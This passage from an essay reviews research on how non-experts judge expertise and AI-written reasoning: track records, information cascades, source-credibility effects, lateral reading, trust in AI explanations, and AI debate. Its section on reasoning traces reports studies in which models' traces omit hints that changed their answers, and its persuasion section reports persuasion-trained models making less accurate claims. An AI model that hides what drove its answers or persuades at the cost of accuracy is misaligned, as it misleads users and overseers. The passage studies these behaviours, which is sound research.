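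Levy would therefore rather improve the signals of expertise than people's ability to read them. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller's reputation, governments made rules and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans. He doesn't say in detail how this would work, and he admits that whoever controlled it would be tempted to abuse their power. Such a system also wouldn't help someone who has to judge the example essay now.

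His argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted a long time. He points out that if a criterion settles a question easily, people have usually used it already and the dispute is over. The remaining disputes are therefore those where the criteria work worst. The dispute over the additive may not be one of them. A reader who discovers that no toxicologist has ever published on the compound has learned something useful without judging a whole field. The criteria also don't have to work perfectly to be worth using. A consensus among credentialed researchers is still evidence if it is more likely to form around true claims than false ones, even when an outsider can't tell exactly how independent the researchers were.

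### Track records in a simulated community

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to test how well they would work if everyone could see everyone else's complete and correctly scored record.

The simulated scientists are trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also look up who has the best record so far and average those people's beliefs. The choosiest listen only to the top 5% of the community, and the least choosy to the top half. Each scientist's new belief in a hypothesis H is:

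New belief in H = c × (belief based on own toss) + (1 − c) × (average belief of the chosen scientists)

The weight c is between 0 and 1 and differs from one scientist to another. A track record is the average score for predicting tosses. If p is the probability the scientist gave to heads, the score for one toss is:

1 − (p − result)²

The result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Someone who gave heads a 30% chance scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails.

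Huang uses the term meta-expertise for the ability to recognize experts. To measure it for the whole community, she gives each scientist a status score, which is high if many others listen to them, especially others who are good at picking high-status people. She then calculates the correlation between status and the accuracy of people's beliefs about the coin. An outsider can safely trust the most prestigious scientists if the correlation is close to 1, but not if it is close to 0, because prestige then doesn't indicate whose beliefs are accurate.

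She ran each version 600 times, with 100 rounds per run. When scientists ranked one another but relied only on their own tosses, status soon became a good guide to accuracy. When they also listened to the top-ranked scientists, status was much more weakly correlated with accuracy, and beliefs were less accurate on average.

Early luck can make a worse forecaster look better. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who always predicts heads with certainty has a 22% chance of a perfect score of 1 after three tosses, while someone who correctly gives heads a 60% chance can't score above 0.84. In the long run the first person would average 0.60 and the second 0.76, but by then many others may have copied the first person because of a lucky start.

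Copying also makes people's beliefs more alike, which makes it harder to tell them apart by their track records. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 70% needs about 84 tosses to pull clearly ahead (by twice the typical chance variation) of someone who says 50%. They need about 8,400 tosses to pull as clearly ahead of someone who says 72%.

When the scientists ignored one another until the 51st round, their beliefs became much more accurate once they started listening, although status then became a worse guide as their beliefs converged. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less. Neither change is easy to arrange, because experiments cost money and each scientist has a good reason to listen to whoever has done best so far.

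A weak correlation matters less than it seems to because, as Huang notes, picking the wrong person does little harm when everyone believes nearly the same thing. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, but it depends on how the scientists learn. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, they learn slowly, by trial and error, whom to consult, and the community ends up relying on its most reliable members. Real research probably falls between the two models. Huang suggests that psychology may offer a real example, though she says the parallel is imperfect. Early findings on priming (the effect of subtle cues on behaviour) shaped later research before other teams failed to reproduce them.

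### When followers count, and when they don't

Goldman argued that an expert who merely follows another adds no evidence. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2007) that this is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He defends, with qualifications, siding with the larger number of experts.

The principle can fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all biochemists are careful and judge claims like step 2 correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are careless and do no better than a coin toss. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that one biochemist accepts step 2 should become 70% confident. A colleague who hasn't looked at the evidence then adopts the same view. If colleagues follow careful biochemists 80% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, the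 reader should now be 79% confident. The colleague's agreement is some evidence that the first biochemist is careful, though it adds nothing new about the gut. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because the colleague is more likely to follow if step 2 is true than if it is false.

Coady thinks Goldman's principle points toward a real danger, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose the members of a group decide one after another whether step 2 is right. Each has a piece of evidence that points the right way two times out of three, and each can see what the earlier members decided. If the earlier decisions and a member's own evidence balance out, the member follows their own evidence. Once one answer is ahead by two, the next member should choose it whatever their own evidence suggests, and so should everyone after that. The group will settle on the wrong answer 20% of the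 time, whether it has 50 members or 5,000, so its agreement is no stronger evidence than agreement between two people who decided independently. If 101 members each reported only their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 1,000.

In any community whose members admire one another, a view can spread without anyone examining it. Suppose the members of a reading group can't think of a good reason for a view that a respected member holds, but assume he must have one because he is clever. If they all pass the view on, an outsider may hear it from a dozen intelligent people, none of whom has examined it. The respected member may not have examined it closely either, especially if it lies outside his own field. He may even take the group's agreement as confirmation.

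It is better to ask a well-known expert for his reasons than to rely on his reputation. People who find that awkward can look for someone less well known who makes the same argument and see whether it still seems good. Lewis's advice to state one's own impression separately from one's final belief also helps, because it lets others see how many people have looked at the evidence. An outsider can also ask each person what convinced them. If a dozen people name the same expert, the outsider has one opinion about the argument and, at most, a dozen favourable opinions of that expert.

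### How names and labels change people's judgments

When people can't judge what a claim says, its source affects how credible they find it. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each person saw one statement credited to a scientist and another credited to a spiritual guru, with the pairing chosen at random. On a seven-point scale, people rated the statements 0.70 points more credible when they were credited to the scientist. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's.

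The scientist's advantage only shrank as religiosity rose, although the researchers had expected very religious people to prefer the guru. It appeared in every country and was smallest in Japan, China and India. The study didn't test the statements without a source, so we can't tell whether the scientist made nonsense more credible or the guru made it less so. The scientist also appeared in front of a chalkboard and the guru in front of stars, which may have contributed to the difference. Many people may have chosen the midpoint to avoid committing themselves, which would be sensible if they couldn't understand the statement.

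It is often reasonable to trust scientists more than gurus about a difficult claim. But people who did so also accepted meaningless statements that appeared to come from a scientist, and it is much easier to choose between a scientist and a guru than between two biochemists.

Knowing more about a subject doesn't stop people from being swayed by an author's reputation. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0% to 100%. For each argument, about half of the participants were told who had written it. One was an informal case for thinking that a million sevens in a row appear somewhere in the digits of pi. Participants rated it 8 points higher when they knew it came from Timothy Gowers, a well-known Cambridge mathematician.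 Another, by J. E. Littlewood, relied on a picture. Mathematicians rated it 17 points higher when they knew he had written it, but students didn't rate it higher, apparently because many of them had learned to reject any argument from a picture.

The third argument was a formal proof from a textbook, and naming the source made no clear difference. Naming the source also made no clear difference in a second experiment, in which 71 mathematicians read a harder proof by the famous mathematician George Pólya. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name matters only when readers are still unsure after reading the argument. These experiments are close to a direct test of Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority. The claim held, at least roughly, for proofs that mathematicians could follow to the end, and failed for arguments that left room for doubt. One participant explained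 that a reputable mathematician would presumably have mentioned any evidence against his own conclusion.

The evidence about proofs is less certain than the rest. In a third experiment, with 214 mathematicians, the difference for the textbook proof narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small effect is possible. Readers of very long proofs might also have enough doubt for the author's name to influence them. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians are sometimes highly convinced by authority, and sometimes not fully convinced by proofs they have read.

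Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, tested a label that has nothing to do with expertise. They gave 505 American adults 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that something works. Some participants saw every comment labelled as the work of a human, some as the work of an AI, and others saw one of two mixed labels or none. In fact, people had written all of the comments with help from AI. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings for the comments with fallacies:

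| Label | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings. So people who saw no label rated good reasoning about 1.4 points higher than bad reasoning, while people who saw the human label rated it only about 0.5 points higher. Those who saw the human label were no less confident, and those who saw either of the two labels that put the human first finished about three minutes sooner. Nahar and colleagues think the label encouraged them to read less carefully.

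These fallacies required no specialist knowledge to spot, though even expert annotators often disagree about them. The effect is surprisingly large. As shares of the rating scale, the results of the three studies compare like this:

| What changed | Who judged | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist instead of a guru, for nonsense | People in 24 countries | 12% |
| Gowers's name on an informal argument | Mathematicians and students | 8% |
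| Littlewood's name on an argument from a picture | Mathematicians | 17% |
| A human label instead of none, for fallacies | American adults | 24% |

In the earlier experiments on neuroscience, replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised ratings by 12%. The source of an explanation can therefore affect ratings as much as its quality does. But people in these experiments never had to choose between two experts, one of whom was right, so the results don't show how often people choose correctly.

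### Leaving the page

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) came closer to testing that. The researchers watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites and search for information on social and political questions. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and examine it closely, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers looked at a site briefly, then opened new tabs to find out what other people said about it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better-supported conclusions than the other two groups in a fraction of the time.

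In one task, participants, including historians, compared the websites of the main professional body for American paediatricians and a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians relied on features such as fonts and footnotes, and several judged the breakaway group more reputable. Their training may have misled them. Footnotes are a reasonable sign of care in academic publishing, where editors and reviewers keep some check on what authors cite, but anyone can put them on a website.

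The study compared only ten fact-checkers with ten historians, so it can't measure the difference precisely, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students who did read laterally still searched badly, for example by leaving out the quotation marks needed to find an exact phrase. Researchers have since taught lateral reading in high schools and colleges, and students have generally become better at checking unfamiliar sites. But those lessons mostly concern who is behind a website, and it is easier to find out that a real biochemist wrote a page than whether she is right about the additive.

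Levy could reply that lateral reading is another way of extending trust. Someone who distrusts mainstream medicine might look up the two groups of paediatricians, read that the small one had stood up to the establishment, and trust it more. That is a fair point about people who start with very bad sources, but the historians presumably trusted much the same newspapers and universities as the fact-checkers. They went wrong because they didn't consult those sources, and advice can correct that mistake.

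### Cues that are hard to imitate

Lateral reading works because it directs the reader to evidence the source doesn't control. A website's owner can choose its logo, domain name and footnotes, an author can claim a title or add a label about who wrote the text, and a confident speaker can practise quick answers. These signals are easy to imitate, so they are weak evidence of expertise. A source will find it harder to control what other researchers say, or whether a prediction that anyone can check comes true. A long record of correct predictions is better evidence than a short one, which may be luck.

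Degrees and university posts are hard to fake, but people with something to sell only need to find someone with real credentials who agrees with them. Suppose 2,000 toxicologists could judge step 2, and 5% of them would reject it if it were true and 80% if it were false. A manufacturer who wants one to speak against the essay would have 100 to choose from even if step 2 were true. Since the manufacturer could find a willing toxicologist either way, the one in its press release gives the reader almost no evidence about step 2, however good her credentials are.

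The opinion of a toxicologist whom the reader picks at random from the 2,000 is much better evidence, even if she has the same qualifications as the first, because nobody with an interest in the answer chose her. If she rejects step 2, the likelihood ratio against it is 80/5, or 16, and a reader who started at even odds should now give step 2 a 6% chance of being true. If she accepts it, that probability rises from 50% to 83%.

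The same applies to experts whom the essay's author cites. The reader could find a recent review that neither side has mentioned and write to its author, or look for a survey of the whole field. They would still have to decide whose list of toxicologists to pick from. If the manufacturers have set up their own institute, with members and prizes, the reader can only know to avoid its list by relying on institutions they already trust.

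## How people assess reasoning written by AI systems

A reader who can't find an independent toxicologist may ask an AI system whether step 2 of the example essay is right. The response will probably include a fluent explanation, whether or not the answer is correct. Some systems also display a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. The explanation and trace will help readers decide whether to believe the answer if they can tell good explanations from bad ones, but otherwise may only make them more confident in it.

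### How confident explanations make people

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in an AI model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text, so for 350 multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured how probable the model made its chosen answer compared with the alternatives. For 336 trivia questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Then 301 people recruited online read some of the questions with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

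Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. For calibration error, they grouped the answers by how much confidence people had in them, and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

Calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose people give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and half of those are right. They give another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 40% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment.

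| Model and questions | Whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | The model's | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | Readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | The model's | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
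| PaLM2, multiple choice | Readers of matched wording | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | The model's | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | Readers of matched wording | 0.11 | 0.69 |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. Those who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at judging the answers than those who didn't.

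In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in the same answers when the explanations were longer, but they didn't become better at spotting the wrong ones. Across all three models, discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data moderately favoured no real difference. This resembles what happened when Goldberg and colleagues padded peer reviews, although the extra words here were meant to give reasons.

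The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's confidence. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses where it already did. The resulting "matched wording" rows in the table show better discrimination for all three models.

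This was a simulation that reused existing responses, and Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data. The improvement doesn't seem to depend entirely on that choice, since discrimination for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. A further experiment, with 81 people and a different way of producing the wording, gave similar results.

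Readers made better judgments because the wording conveyed the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and that estimate happened to be informative. They deferred to it without getting better at assessing the reasoning, and they had no way to check whether the model expressed more doubt when it was more likely to be wrong.

Matched wording also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. In those experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one, but it would still be useful to the reader of the example essay, who could suspend judgment about step 2 or look for a biochemist.

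### Sources and contradictions

Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested other features of AI answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first asked people to think aloud while using an AI system to answer factual questions, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources or when the explanation contained contradictions.

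A contradiction is one of the few flaws readers can see without knowing the subject. If an explanation of step 2 describes the compound as harmless in one paragraph and toxic in the next, at least one paragraph is wrong. But a consistent explanation can still be false, and models that write more consistently will give readers fewer chances to notice mistakes this way.

Sources help by giving the reader somewhere else to look, as lateral reading does, but they can also raise trust without supporting the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant, and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, but less trust if they had checked them. This is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who measured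 whether people relied on wrong answers, not how much trust they reported. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that a list of sources under an answer about step 2 gives little reason to trust it until someone opens them.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

People can ignore an explanation if they can work out the answer themselves. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati therefore used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants were high-school graduates, who could be expected to recognize the subject matter but not to solve most of the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning traces are available. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer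 was correct, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what most commercial systems display. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations, written after the answer was fixed. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these after being given the problem and R1's answer. In the one-sided version, V3 had to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. In the two-sided version, it had to give reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

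False trust is the share of the answers a reader accepts that are in fact wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

These were the results, in percent:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 57.5 |
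| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 41.9 | 60.5 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 57.3 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

The last column uses figures from the statistical appendix, which agree with the acceptance rates. The main tables give slightly different figures, including 53.8% for the answer alone and 60.4% for both traces and two-sided explanations.

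Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right half the time. No group did much better, even when money was at stake.

One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept right answers and somewhat more likely to accept wrong ones. People who saw reasoning traces accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That conclusion fits their results for one-sided explanations better than their results for traces.

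Palod and colleagues also write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their table shows that false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. They suggest in a footnote that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, but false trust was still at least slightly lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

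### Whether only two-sided explanations help

Palod and colleagues' main conclusion is that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, where traces did just as well.

Palod and colleagues compared people who saw two-sided explanations with each of the other groups, using a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). But the paper's direct estimate of the same gap is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which is compatible with no difference. Palod and colleagues found no sign of a difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and traces (p = 0.933).

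They didn't test the difference between traces and the answer alone, which is 7.4 points, slightly larger than the difference for two-sided explanations. A simple test on the counts, which ignores that each person judged eight answers, gives p-values of about 0.14 for traces and 0.15 for two-sided explanations. The evidence that traces improve accuracy is therefore about as good as the evidence that two-sided explanations do, and neither is strong.

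The two-sided group and the people who read summaries of traces accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation, although the differences were small for those who read summaries. Palod and colleagues, however, describe the two-sided group as the only one that did so.

There is better evidence that two-sided explanations are safer than one-sided ones. In the regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). But the unadjusted estimate is compatible with no difference, and Palod and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences of a few points.

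The results depend on who counts as a non-expert. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, people judged correctly 58.9% of the time with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. False trust was also slightly lower with traces (43.9%) than with two-sided explanations (45.9%). Two-sided explanations did best when people thought they might solve the problem with more time. These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so the order could easily change in another experiment, but the results don't suggest that two-sided explanations are especially good for people who know least.

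The equal accuracy of traces and two-sided explanations also depends on the share of the AI's answers that are right. If people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same but 90% of the AI's answers were right, they would judge 72% of the answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. If only 10% were right, the figures would be 49% and 55%. Traces suit a reliable system better because people who see them accept more answers. But a reader who accepted every answer from the reliable system without reading the explanations would be right 90% of the time. Knowing how often a system is right can therefore help more than reading its explanations.

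The reasons against an answer in the two-sided condition also didn't come from a critic who had found a mistake. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply the symmetry property, make an error in integration by parts or forget a factor of one half. Anyone could make these mistakes, and listing them doesn't show whether R1 did. In the debate between AI systems that Irving and colleagues designed, the critic would have to point to a particular mistake.

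### Explanations that people find helpful

After each problem, everyone who had seen an explanation or trace said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. The one-sided explanations came from V3, a model that was given R1's answer and told to defend it, and they contained no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

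When people found a model's reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6%, and their judgments were correct 66.7% of the time. Palod and colleagues think that convincing traces make people worse at detecting mistakes, but the figures can't show this because people may also call a trace helpful after deciding that the answer is right. The figures do show that people's sense of having understood the model's reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, much as people overrate their understanding of zippers and helicopters.

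### Why a trace is not a record

A model writes a reasoning trace one small piece of text at a time, and each piece affects what comes next, including the answer. This gives the model room for intermediate calculations and often improves its answers. But the model does its calculations with large arrays of numbers, and nothing guarantees that the trace describes them accurately or completely, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

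Researchers can test this by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor believed the answer was A. When a hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and those from DeepSeek R1, the model in Palod and colleagues' experiment, did so 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average, so a reader couldn't have taken a longer trace as a sign of honesty.

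Another experiment shows that reasoning text need not make sense to help the model that writes it. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find paths through mazes. Some learned from the correct steps of a search procedure, and others from steps that belonged to different mazes. The models trained on irrelevant steps found correct paths about as often as those trained on correct steps, and sometimes more often. Models trained on correct steps could also write invalid steps and then give a correct path. These were small models doing one task, so the result may not apply to a large model that writes in English.

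Obvious cases of invented justification seem to be less common in large models. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible justification each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs, but DeepSeek R1 on only 0.37%. The test catches only explanations that lead to a contradiction, so it can't show that the rest are accurate.

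If a trace misreports how a model reached an answer, that may matter less than it seems for deciding whether to believe the answer. Even if R1 reached its value for the integral in an entirely different way, the steps in the trace would prove that value if they were valid. People also sometimes guess an answer and find the proof later. But participants who couldn't solve the problems would often have been unable to tell whether the steps were valid. If they accepted the answer because the trace seemed to show careful thinking, they were relying on the trace as evidence about the model, and traces are much less reliable for that purpose.

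### Whether traces invite deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning traces lead people to defer to AI systems without good reason. Traces contain phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which people associate with a person thinking. Readers may then treat the system as a thinker, and so as something that could make a judgment for them.

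Lack and colleagues think that readers will defer to an AI system only if they believe both that it can think and that it is more capable than they are. The first belief isn't enough, since few people would ask a random person to calculate the dose of a drug, even though they know that person can think. Lack and colleagues think that many readers already hold the second belief, because people have long regarded machines as precise and objective, and because researchers and companies have promoted AI as better than human experts. Together, the two beliefs can lead people to replace their own view of the evidence with the system's answer, when they should only add that answer to the evidence they have.

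Lack and colleagues describe medical studies in which participants received AI advice with explanations. In one, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations of skin diagnoses made laypeople more likely to follow wrong AI advice, while experienced doctors were more resistant. Lack and colleagues also cite research on Google's AI summaries, in which fewer than 1% of users clicked a link to check the summary against its source. This is weaker evidence, since people may not think a casual search is worth checking.

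Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking AI models for reasons. Even a perfectly accurate trace would not be enough, they argue, because it might accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. They would rather rely on tests of whether a system works. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs because clinical trials show that they work, without knowing exactly how. Relying on tests is close to Goldman's view that a track record may be the best evidence of expertise, and it has the same limitation, since a good record on other questions helps with step 2 only if those questions were similar.

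The argument is conceptual, and the paper states explicitly that traces do not necessarily increase deference. Palod and colleagues' results give the argument limited support. People who saw full traces accepted more answers, but they still rejected over a third, and nearly all the extra answers they accepted were correct. Summaries hardly changed the overall acceptance rate. The belief that AI is superior may not be universal, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were much less impressed by fallacies labeled as AI than by the same fallacies labeled as human.

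Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested more directly whether giving reasons makes an AI system seem more intelligent. They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant next to a Reddit post. For some users the assistant only summarized the post, while for others it also labelled the topic and checked facts. Half of the users also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained the output.

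The panel did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. Displaying three functions made people think the assistant could do more things. This was the only main effect of the two changes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People who thought the assistant was intelligent also tended to find it more humanlike and trust it more, but these are correlations between answers they gave at the same time.

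A brief panel is a much weaker cue than a full trace, which can run to hundreds of words of apparent deliberation. Mao and colleagues also didn't ask whether people accepted wrong answers, and someone could accept an explanation without thinking more highly of the system that produced it. Their experiment is a reason to doubt that merely displaying reasons impresses people, but it leaves open whether long traces do.

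### Information and persuasion

Someone who asks an AI system about step 2 can also argue with it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied such conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments with 76,977 people, they used 19 language models to try to change people's minds on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

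Further training for persuasion increased the models' effect on people's views by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person had a smaller effect. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the models to give more information, but where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

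A reader faced with dozens of specific claims in a few minutes can check hardly any of them, so the number of claims becomes a surface cue, like the length of a peer review. The results show that the same methods produced more persuasion and more errors, so being persuaded was a poor sign that the information was right. They don't show that false claims persuaded people better than true ones would have.

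In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. By Alexander's reasoning, if a system can make almost any case sound convincing, being convinced by it is hardly evidence that the case is right.

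### When the judge is also an AI model

Studies increasingly use AI models to rate reasoning because this is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. The results show how those models rate text, and human readers might rate it differently.

In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a version of Claude rate the reasoning in 3,563 peer reviews of machine learning papers. It scored each review from 1 to 5, based on features such as whether the review gave specific evidence and made refutable claims. In the comparison between AI and human reviewers, 101 reviews by an AI system averaged 3.50, and 1,155 that people had written for three conferences in 2025 averaged 2.86.

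Much of this advantage may have come from length. The AI-written reviews were longer, and the gap fell from 0.65 points to 0.17 after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length and for where the reviews came from. The exact figure is doubtful, however, because all the AI-written reviews came from a single source and all the human ones came from the conferences. The equation as Chen and colleagues print it therefore can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of the source, and it has no unique solution. Their estimate for length doesn't have this problem. Doubling a review's length went with a score about 0.25 points higher. Some of that could be legitimate, since a reviewer who has found more problems needs more words to describe them.

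The two sets of reviews also covered different papers, and the AI-written reviews came from a public showcase whose owners may have picked good examples. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that the AI system reviews papers better than people do.

The judging model never received the papers, so a review that falsely claimed a paper had omitted an experiment could still score well for being specific. In a small test, Chen and colleagues had an AI model write pairs of reviews of similar length, one built around a serious criticism and the other around minor requests. The judge preferred the serious one in 33 of 35 pairs. But nobody checked whether the criticisms were correct, and models from the same family wrote and rated the reviews. When Chen and colleagues had two versions of Claude categorize the same reviews, the two versions chose the same category only 33% of the time.

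Chen and colleagues could show only that length and ratings were correlated. Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, in which people were the judges, provides the evidence that extra length raises ratings even when it adds nothing useful.

A reader could ask an AI model to rate the reasoning in the example essay. Given only the text, the model can identify vague claims and conclusions that don't follow, as an attentive non-expert could. Its rating would be little evidence of whether step 2 is true unless the model also had reliable information about the compound, and the reader would then need a reason to trust the model on biochemistry.

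## Whether hearing both sides helps a reader who cannot check either

An AI system that explains its own answer about step 2 gives the reader only one side, and so does the example essay. Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether a judge does better after hearing a debate. In most experiments since then, two debaters defend different answers, exactly one of which is right, and a judge then chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single consultant defend one answer. They generally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

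### Early experiments

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, had the whole story and could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round reduced their score by about as much as lowering their probability for the right answer from 83% to 80%. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which they heard from only one expert. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

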